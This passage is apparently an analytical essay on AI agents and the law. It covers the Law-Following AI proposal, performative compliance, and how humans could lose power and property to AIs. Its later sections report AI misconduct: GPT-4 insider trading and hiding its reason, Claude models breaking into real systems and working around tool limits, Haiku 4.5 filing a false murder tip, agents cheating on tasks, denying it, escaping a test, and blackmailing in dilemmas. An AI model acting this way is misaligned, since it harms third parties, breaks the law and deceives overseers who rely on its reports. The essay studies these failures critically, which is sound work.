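Kulveit and his co-authors argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and an economy that depends on educated people suffers if they strike or leave. Once AIs do the work and the policing, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

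Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of the US federal government's revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI that replaces a worker pays neither, because AI systems are not taxable persons. Governments could instead tax the companies that run AIs, and would then depend less on workers for revenue.

*Position* (2026), which advocates taxing tokens, the chunks of text AI models process, compares that future with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the government doesn't depend on their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, but Venezuela's institutions collapsed after decades of democracy. So a government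 that doesn't need its people may still treat them well, but they have fewer ways to make it do so.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AIs could be very good if the AIs are aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerged. The first objection doesn't apply to misaligned AIs that merely obey the law. The second is stronger, because voters who lost their jobs would probably demand action while they still had power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. But each step might look harmless or even be popular, like the AI advisers in Critch and Tsimerman's story, and people wouldn't know from any single step that it was time to resist.

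### Whether today's shares will buy galaxies

Trammell and Patel's essay helped start an argument in 2026 about what today's investments would be worth after AI transformed the economy. They had argued that once machines could replace all labour, inherited fortunes might keep growing and concentrating indefinitely. Some people in Silicon Valley concluded from such arguments that they had a few years to get rich or else join a permanent underclass, and that the owners of AI shares would one day own planets or galaxies.

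Alexander made fun of this in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks a few oligarchs end up owning everything only in "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and limitless plenty. Even then, he jokes, the worst that can happen is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

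Other critics thought the idea showed a lack of imagination. They argued that property rights are entries in government databases, and that governments can enforce these rights only while they have the power to. A superintelligence that wanted the galaxies would have no reason to hand them to shareholders. If it cared about appearances, it could persuade people to sign their property away in valid contracts. A superintelligence that cared about people would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

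*Dos Capital* argues that Trammell and Patel take too much for granted. Their prediction depends on people remaining the main owners of capital, investing sensibly while far cleverer minds compete with them, and having their claims respected "at unlimited scale". *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* disputes the economics, arguing that capital would take nearly all income only if machines replaced people in every task or the return on capital stayed high however much of it accumulated.

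The defenders' best reply is that AIs may end up obeying somebody. If companies train AIs to follow published instructions, an executive who wanted to take everything would have to change those instructions in public or conspire with the staff who train them. Alexander adds, in his earlier post, that with several powerful companies and governments in the world, perhaps no group could assemble the 51% of power needed for a coup. The people in charge would mostly be rich already, so they would have reason to keep money valuable. Shareholdings could even be a focal point for dividing up space, since they are written down and everyone knows about them. But it would be simpler for a small group that controlled a superintelligence to split everything equally among themselves and leave out the other shareholders.

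That defence relies on AIs doing as they are told. It is weaker if the AIs have goals of their own and merely obey the law, because they could then use the political process as any other interest group does.

### Owners without votes

People can be outvoted and still keep their property. Foreigners held about $31 trillion of American shares and bonds in 2024, though they could not vote in American elections. The Constitution protects their property too. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for two ships the American government had requisitioned, even though the United States did not recognise the Soviet government. British wives won the right to own property in 1882, 36 years before any woman could vote in a parliamentary election.

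These examples support the view that laws tend to persist once they are in place. The US Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes, and it is hard to amend because 38 states must agree. People who owned a little of every AI company would also be harder to single out than people who owned only farmland. If AIs held shares in the same companies, a law that hurt shareholders would hurt the AIs too.

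But Victorian wives had, and foreign investors have, help that people living among AIs might lack. Members of Parliament did not want sons-in-law to squander their daughters' inheritances. Foreign investors can sell their investments and go home, and their governments will bargain for them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a new tax on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. Congress dropped that tax the next month, after the other G7 countries made a concession. People living in a worldwide AI economy would have no other country to go to and no outside government to negotiate for them.

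Foreigners without a strong government behind them, or whom voters disliked, sometimes fared worse. In 1913 California barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland. The law mentioned no nationality, but it was aimed at Japanese farmers, whom federal law prevented from becoming citizens. Japan protested without success. The US Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1923, and California's stayed in force until the state's Supreme Court struck it down in 1952. A legislature of AIs could similarly exclude humans from owning property without mentioning them, for example by requiring owners to be able to process a thousand documents a second.

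People might therefore protect themselves better by keeping control of the government than by keeping a large share of the wealth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that human political power on Earth will outlast human economic power, and Alexander thinks voters would quite likely tax the largest fortunes. In the example with growth of 5% and 10%, an annual tax of about 4.5% on AI wealth would keep the human share at 99% forever, even if the government threw the money away. But governments would have to agree on the tax, because AIs could lawfully move to any country without it.

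## Building obedience to law into the AI itself

A tax on AI wealth, or a law protecting human homeowners, helps people only if AIs obey it. Some legal scholars want to build AIs that obey the law even when they face no penalty and gain nothing from the legal order.

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that governments should require some AI agents to be built to obey the law. They mean agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, though they would want a statute to use a broader definition. A law-following agent would work loyally for its user but refuse to break the law, even if the user ordered it to or illegal means were the easiest way to do a lawful job. It would not have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about the core of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules against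 injuring people than about the rules on jaywalking.

The duty to refuse comes from the law on human employees and other agents. A bookkeeper has no duty to obey an order to falsify the accounts, and she is personally liable if she obeys. The law can allow employers wide power to give orders partly because the people who carry them out remain liable for what they do. If an employer could replace the bookkeeper with software that couldn't be held liable, he could use it to do things that few employees would risk doing.

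O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about agents that work for governments. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the pharmacist acted on the note in good faith, and some states are immune from such lawsuits.

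Human officials can also stop a government from seizing power illegally by refusing orders. In August 1991, during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. AI soldiers that cared only about their commander's wishes would have obeyed the order.

### Duties without rights

An AI can't break a law that doesn't apply to it, so O'Keefe and colleagues want to impose legal duties on AI agents directly. They would make each agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat its actions as its own and hold them to a standard. The agent could have these duties without having rights or being a legal person. The law already separates rights from duties for infants, who have only rights. So the proposal could probably coexist with the state laws that forbid AI personhood.

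The only example of duties without rights that O'Keefe and colleagues mention is slavery, which they reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, found more useful precedents in Spanish and British law. In Spain, an investment fund, the owners' association of a block of flats and a dead person's unclaimed estate are not legal persons, but they can have a tax number and their own money, and people can sue them. British unit trusts, a kind of investment fund, are similar. An AI agent could likewise have its own money to pay fines, and a regulator could inspect the agent before launch, as regulators do with funds.

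These precedents show whom to sue and where the money would come from. They are less helpful for getting an AI agent to obey the law, because a fund acts through human managers whom a regulator can ban. An AI agent would act by itself and might not be deterred by losing the money.

The duties, then, are mainly meant to give people a standard for building agents. O'Keefe and colleagues would enforce it mostly against the humans who develop, own, deploy or use agents. Before a government department used an agent, it might have to show that the agent had passed a test of obedience to the law. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent had talked them into. Law-following agents could refuse to do business with agents that had no certificate, and chips could block uncertified agents from running.

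More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some worried that calling an AI a legal actor would distract attention from the company that made it. Others thought the proposal gave AIs too few rights, because to decide fairly whether an AI broke the law, a court might have to allow it a lawyer, a defence and an appeal. Some participants wanted to go further and give AIs contract and property rights, which the proceedings describe as a possible alternative if law-following AI doesn't arrive in time.

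The participants also disagreed about whether the proposal is needed in the private sector. Optimists thought companies would build careful agents if they had to pay for the damage those agents caused. Sceptics pointed out that the companies will be insured, so the incentive depends on whether insurers can price the risk or make their customers reduce it. Insurers don't seem to have managed this with cybersecurity. Few participants denied that lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than they restrain its human officials.

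### An order to delete some emails

Suppose a company digs the foundations of a data centre next to the woman's house, and cracks appear in her walls. The company's engineers had warned by email that this would happen. She writes to complain and mentions a lawyer. The manager then tells the AI agent that runs the company's email system to delete the engineers' messages.

American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and destroying evidence can be a crime. An agent that had to follow these rules would refuse a manager's request to delete relevant emails. The manager could still delete them himself, but he would risk being caught and could not blame the software.

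O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its user and, much like Holmes's bad man, cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. Suppose the company will have to pay the woman $500,000 if the emails come out and $50,000 if they don't. If the henchman deletes them and someone finds out, the company will pay the $500,000 plus a $1 million penalty. With a 10% chance of discovery, deleting the emails costs the company $195,000 on average, compared with $500,000 for keeping them, so the henchman deletes them. It would keep them only if the chance of discovery were above about 31%. If it could hide the deletion well enough to lower that chance to 1%, the penalty would have to be about $45 million to deter it.

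An AI henchman that destroys evidence may be worse than Holmes's bad man. It is closer to the "very bad man" described by the philosopher David Luban, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite. The very bad man also refuses to pay the fine and obstructs anyone trying to collect it. The AI might even hide the deletion from the manager so that he could truthfully deny knowing about it. Unlike a human accomplice, it would have no selfish reason to testify against him in exchange for a lighter sentence.

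A law-following agent doesn't make this calculation. It acts like someone with Hart's internal point of view, who treats the rule itself as a reason to keep the emails. It need not think the rule is good. A driver may think a one-way street is pointless and still regard driving the wrong way down it as a mistake, even when the street is empty. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI could really accept a rule in this sense. For their purposes, the AI only needs to behave as if it did.

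There would probably be a market for henchmen. Most people would be horrified if their agent seriously hurt somebody, but many might not mind if it broke a few minor rules for them. If the manager can buy a henchman for the same price as a law-following agent, the woman's safety depends on the manager's honesty. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to leave the choice to customers.

### What the agent meant to do

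The case is harder if the company routinely deletes all emails after two years. Deleting messages on Tuesday to hide them, after the complaint arrived, would be illegal, even though the agent might have deleted the same messages on Monday as part of its normal work.

Human courts struggle with this difference too. In 2001, as the energy company Enron was collapsing, its auditor Arthur Andersen reminded staff of its policy on discarding documents, and they shredded large numbers of them. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. In 2005, when the firm had almost ceased to exist, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had allowed the jury to convict even if the firm honestly believed it was acting lawfully.

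People disagree about whether an AI can believe or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem. A court could assume that an agent knows whatever is in the information it was given for the task, so an agent that had processed the woman's letter would know about her complaint. The agent's written reasoning could serve as evidence of its purpose, though that reasoning may not be what drove its behaviour. Researchers might one day read its aims from its internal workings. Or courts could ignore intent and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

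Half the scholars at the workshop thought a person's intention is what he actually has in mind, and the other half thought it is whatever best explains and predicts his behaviour. Most preferred the second view for AIs, although many doubted that AIs have mental states at all.

For the emails, the easiest solution may be to drop the intent requirement and forbid the agent to delete anything relevant to a foreseeable dispute. The company would have to store more old email, which is cheap. But the manager could get around this rule by having one agent read the complaint and tell him which messages are dangerous, then giving a second agent, which has never seen the complaint, a list of old files to delete. Neither agent would know about both the complaint and the deletion. To prevent this, the second agent would have to ask why the manager wanted those particular files deleted, or the law would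 have to treat what one of the company's agents knows as known to all of them.

### Unclear and conflicting laws

In 2007 a Florida fisherman, John Yates, was caught with undersized grouper and had a crew member throw the fish overboard before an inspector could seize them. Prosecutors charged him under a law, passed after the Enron scandal, that forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Although a fish is a tangible object, even a very good lawyer could not have been sure how the Supreme Court would rule. In 2015 it decided by five votes to four that the law covered only objects used to record or preserve information.

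O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent follow its own best reading of the law, but worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The prediction must exclude wins that don't show the conduct is legal, such as an acquittal the agent expects because it will bribe the judge or because the evidence will be gone. The email agent would have to predict how a court would rule if the court knew everything the agent knows. Courts rarely hear cases about some laws that bind governments, so prediction would be little help with those.

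An agent also needs to know how much legal risk it may take. An agent that refused whenever there was a 1% chance that an act was illegal would be nearly useless, and one that went ahead at 49% would be reckless. O'Keefe and colleagues think the right level of obedience is probably below 100% for some laws. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, as the workshop proceedings note. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. Caution can even lead to deaths, because an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target may endanger the soldiers relying on it.

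Many laws require people to act reasonably instead of setting precise rules. O'Keefe and colleagues report encouraging research on this in the workshop proceedings. When jurors decide whether someone was negligent, they pay more attention to how common a precaution is than to whether it is worth its cost, although most legal scholars think cost and benefit should matter more. Language models do the same. But copying jurors may set too low a standard for an AI that could foresee accidents no juror would think of.

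Two countries' laws can also conflict. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order applied even if a user had asked OpenAI to delete them or a privacy law might require it. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, with an exception for legal claims. An agent running such a system would have to decide whether that exception covers a lawsuit in New York.

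*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the places whose law might apply, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. Human lawyers have rules for choosing among these, and an agent could look them up. But if the user makes the choice, the manager could pick a country that doesn't punish people for destroying emails. The woman would be safer if the agent also had to follow the law of the place where the harm occurs.

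If millions of agents obeyed court rulings, a single judge could change how all of them behave overnight. A judge's honest mistake would then do more damage, and powerful people would have more reason to pressure judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about what law-following agents must do to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

### Obedience as a performance

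An AI agent willing to break the law will still obey it when it expects an inspection, so from the outside it looks the same as an agent that accepts the law. Hernandez Delgado calls this danger "performative compliance" and fears that law-following AI could become a scheme that rewards companies for agents that merely look obedient. The law-following AI proposal centres on tests before launch, when an agent would have the most reason to behave well. Some models already behave differently when they think they are being tested.

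Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on AIs and that law is a more legitimate target than values chosen by a company, but finds no technical reason in the proposal to think that obedience to law is easier to instil than anything else. The hard part is getting an agent to follow any rule when breaking the rule would help it reach its goal. O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this, writing that even an upright user who wants a law-following agent may not get one, because nobody knows how to make advanced AIs reliably do what their users intend.

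Hernandez Delgado would therefore repeat the tests under varied conditions for as long as an agent is in use, and monitor it between tests. Developers might also train the agent on many examples of law-abiding AIs, hoping it would come to see itself as one, but this idea is largely untested. Human legal systems don't assume that everyone is law-abiding, and Hernandez Delgado thinks a system for AIs shouldn't either. This is sensible, but it means the system would still need enforcers, which built-in obedience was supposed to make unnecessary.

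### What developers tell their models about the law

The leading companies already publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The 2025 version that Kolt and colleagues discuss says models must comply with applicable laws. It also ranks instructions in a "chain of command", so a user can't override OpenAI's rules. Read literally, the Model Spec would require an OpenAI model to refuse the manager's order.

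Anthropic relies more on judgement. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, but no general rule that it must obey the law. The rule of law is one of many values that Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help. A firmer rule applies when a business that uses Claude tells it to do something clearly illegal to the business's own customers. The constitution also tells Claude to support checks on power even where the law doesn't require them. An earlier version borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the new one no longer does.

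Claude would probably refuse the manager's order too, because deleting the emails would be dishonest and would harm the woman. The two approaches differ more when an act is illegal but seems harmless, or legal but seems wrong. A company can also rewrite its document at any time, and the model may not follow it. Kolt and colleagues say that developers do not generally design current systems to comply with the law. They add that most legal tests of AI measure how well a model does legal work, and few measure whether it obeys the law while doing other work.

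### Why not just give it good values?

A commenter objected to Hanson in 2009 that engineers who could make robots value the law could presumably give them other good values instead. This is a serious challenge to building obedience into AI. If the engineering works, there is little reason to settle for an AI that merely obeys the law when it could be kind, and if it doesn't work, the AI won't obey the law either. The objection doesn't apply to Hanson's hope that robots will keep the law out of self-interest.

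One reason to build in obedience to law rather than good values is that people would have to agree on which values are good. In early 2024 Google adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider variety of people, and it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into its products. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is reasonable to worry about a small group of developers choosing the values of a system that everyone uses. Neighbours who disagree about religion, abortion and eating meat mostly accept the same laws on theft and contracts. They also accept that a court can settle disputes about what those laws mean, while no court can do the same for disputes about ethics.

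Law is also public and detailed. The woman, her lawyer, a journalist or a rival's AI can look up what the company owes her, and any of them could notice if an agent broke the rule. If the agent were told only to "be fair", the manager could argue that it was fair to tidy up the inbox. Courts may also have decided hundreds of cases under a short statute, many of them about odd situations that no list of values anticipated. When a legislature changes the law, the rules the agent has to follow change too, so nobody has to persuade each AI company to rewrite its document.

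Kolt and colleagues add that law offers methods as well as rules. Judges have centuries of practice applying vague words to new facts by comparing them with earlier cases and asking what a rule is for. An agent could use the same methods to interpret its developer's instructions. For example, if it has been told to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous critic, it could look at how similar requests were decided and why.

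These are good reasons to prefer obedience to law as a goal, but they don't make it easier to achieve. Hernandez Delgado argues that law's advantage may not be real. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes. To follow the spirit, it must work out what each rule is meant to achieve and care about achieving it, which requires much of the moral judgement that law was supposed to replace.

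That goes a little too far. A tax inspector can understand the purpose of a tax she would have voted against and apply it faithfully, because understanding what legislators wanted doesn't require wanting it oneself. Courts can also correct an agent that misunderstands. But Hernandez Delgado is right that the agent must care about something beyond the words of the law.

The 2009 objection is strongest if engineers will either succeed completely or fail completely. They may well end up in between, able to train an agent to keep some clear, checkable rules but not to want what is best for everyone. Training it to obey the law would then help a good deal. An agent that won't steal or destroy evidence, but is otherwise indifferent to the woman, is much less dangerous to her than one with no limits. Kolt and colleagues make a similarly modest claim, calling obedience to law a "lower bound" that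 other kinds of alignment should build on.

### What an obedient agent could still do

The law allows a lot of harmful behavior. In most American states, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond has committed no crime, and an AI agent that obeyed every law could also let the stranger drown. It could also buy all the other houses on a homeowner's street and leave them to rot until she sold hers, as long as it followed the planning rules. Many laws also assume human limits. For example, there was little need for a rule about one buyer making a million offers in a night, because nobody could do it.

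Other laws are unjust. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 allowed federal officers to order bystanders to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. An agent that always obeyed the law would have helped if ordered to. This problem arises mainly with laws that require action. If a law only permits a wrong, an agent can usually decline to take part without breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues don't object to agents that have moral limits as well as legal ones.

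Disobedience can also be the only way to get a bad law changed. Connecticut once banned contraceptives, and in 1961 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the ban partly because the state hardly ever prosecuted anyone under it. Later that year Estelle Griswold opened a birth control clinic in New Haven and was arrested. Her appeal led the Court to strike down the law in 1965. If law-following AIs had been running the state's clinics, none would have opened. Kolt and colleagues therefore see people's ability to resist the law as an advantage, and warn that AIs that never resisted it would cause problems of their own.

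It is hard to build in an exception for unjust laws. If an agent may break any law it believes to be unjust, the safety of people protected by property law depends on the agent's opinion of that law. It would be safer to let agents object and refuse to help, and leave the lawbreaking to people. But if AIs had been the only bystanders, this rule would not have saved anyone from slave catchers unless refusing was itself allowed.

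Obedience also doesn't stop an agent from trying to change a law it dislikes. An agent that wants the woman's land but will never steal it can still draft a bill, fund a campaign or advise a minister, and AIs could lawfully take a great deal from people this way. Being open to revision makes the law an attractive standard for AIs to follow, but it is also a weakness if agents can influence the revisions. Tying agents permanently to the laws of 2026 would prevent this, but it would also stop people from correcting mistakes in the laws that agents follow.

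Legislators might do better with a narrower rule that bars AI agents from political activity on their own behalf, which a law-following agent would obey. American law already has a similar rule for most foreigners, who may live, trade and own houses in the country but may not give money to election campaigns. The rule for AI agents would be harder to apply to advice, because a minister who asks an AI whether to tax land has invited its opinion.

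## How present AI agents treat rules

A law-following agent would obey the law even if its user wanted otherwise or it could gain more by breaking it. Researchers have begun to test how far ordinary agents already do this without being designed to.

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave agents commercial jobs such as building a website, designing merchandise and preparing slides for a pitch. The agents chose copyrighted works that they had no right to use for these jobs, even though public-domain works, which anyone may use, were available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, broke the law more often when the researchers added certain user preferences or time pressure, neither of which is a defence to infringement.

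*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests agents on innocent requests that they can carry out either legally or illegally under EU law. For example, an agent that emails a shop's customers might include people who have opted out. The benchmark checks what the agent enters into a software tool, so a breach is easy to verify. But after the researchers generated extra versions of the requests, in the worst category agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials. The researchers had to discard the other trials, because they don't show whether the agent would have followed the law while doing the task.

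In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues studied how language models respond when users order them to cheat. Their experiments included a game in which people earn more by misreporting a die roll, and another about tax evasion. When people asked for as much cheating as possible, language models obeyed far more often than human helpers. This supports the worry behind law-following AI, that an employer could get software to cheat in ways that few bookkeepers would. Written warnings reduced the cheating, and worked best when they named the exact act forbidden.

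In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. A simulated coworker gave it an inside tip about a merger, which made breaking the law profitable. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it usually hid the real reason from its manager. It traded less often when the chance of getting caught was higher or when its instructions firmly forbade insider trading, but neither stopped it every time. GPT-4 is now long out of date.

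### What agents did outside the test

In all these experiments the wrongdoing was simulated. During 2026, however, several agents affected real people and organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

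Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told to carry out a simulated attack and falsely assured that they had no internet access. This partly excuses them, because a model that believes an attack is simulated might carry it out without meaning to harm anybody.

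The excuse weakened when Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway. However, the models in the four incidents kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, did not hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop.

To look for similar cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of the 481 million records gave Claude no opportunity to break into a system, so dividing four by 481 million would understate how often it does so when it can. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

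Less serious cases came up in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or access token, and got around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

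On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police did not learn where it came from until Anthropic told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports their criticism of the delay.

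When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, it had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms, according to the passage of Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Pennsylvania law did cover the case, since it makes it a misdemeanour for a person to pretend to give the police information about a crime, knowing that he has none. Whoever wrote the instructions overlooked something that legislators had anticipated, which is a good argument for using law as a standard for agents. But the model did not apply that standard unprompted, although its training data probably included plenty about lying to the police.

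### How often agents cheat

Agents also break rules by cheating at their work, which developers call reward hacking. The agent satisfies whatever measures its success without properly doing the job. A cleaner paid for each bin emptied could do the same by hiding the rubbish elsewhere in the house.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 software environments and each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

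The table combines Gray Swan's published figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
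| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models cheat at rates from 8% to almost 63%, so rates vary widely among capable agents, even those from one company. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce cheating. But even the lowest rate adds up for an agent that works all day. If GPT-6.2 Astra did 100 tasks like these and had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. With a 4.1% chance per task, that would rise to over 98%. Real jobs may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, however.

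In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). This is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, since a model that cheated even once was counted as cheating. The refusal to admit it is more troubling for law, because courts and regulators depend heavily on what people tell them.

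Most cheating is not a crime, but an agent looking for a shortcut may also break the law. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) attributes agents' neglect of rules to the way developers judge them. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task learns to neglect everything the reward leaves out. An agent that checks whether it is allowed to open a patient's file might produce the same report as one that doesn't check. The paper therefore introduces a test that examines each step of the work in situations where finishing the task conflicts with the rules. Training agents only on results would teach them something close to the outlook of Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only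 for its consequences to him.

### Whether trained principles carry over

Developers cannot train an agent on every law it might break, so the agent has to extend what it learned to cases nobody anticipated, such as a form for submitting tips about a murder.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did one of these things 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well cut the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

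Kutasov and colleagues then got the same improvement from much less text, using conversations in which the user, rather than Claude, faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight. Claude resisted the temptation in the tests even though it had never practised doing so. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and the misbehaviour rate rose to 19% if the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution.

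Direct practice on the dilemmas also improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. The only other released model with the same training was Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip. One incident can't show that the training was to blame, but a blackmail test would miss this kind of failure.

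Documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefits of such documents survived later training. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which matters for businesses because they often give agents their own names.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that an explanation can change what a model learns from the same examples. They first trained each of two models on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. Suppose two agents both learn not to steal, one because owners have rights and the other because thieves lose customers. They would behave identically until they could steal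 without any customer finding out.

Bad lessons can carry over too. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* that alignment training often generalises poorly. In the same post, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions attempts by Claude and other AIs to cover up forbidden actions.

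Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to current models. Lindsey was writing after a year of real incidents, while Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older models and measured behaviour in invented stories. Anthropic had used methods like theirs since Opus 4.5, and Mythos 5 still went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs. The two accounts are compatible, because teaching a model reasons can work better than drilling it on examples and still leave gaps that people discover only when an agent misbehaves.

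The principles in these experiments came from a company's constitution, and training on law might work better or worse. Judges' written reasons could serve as teaching material, but many legal rules, such as filing deadlines, have no obvious moral point, so an agent could not infer them from good character.

### Fines and written prohibitions

Some researchers have tested penalties, rather than built-in obedience, as a way to restrain groups of agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares a penalty with a written rule in a simulated market, where agents run competing firms and decide how much to produce. If the firms all produce less, prices rise. They can arrange this by dividing the market, so that each avoids making the other's product. Such an agreement between human managers would usually be a crime.

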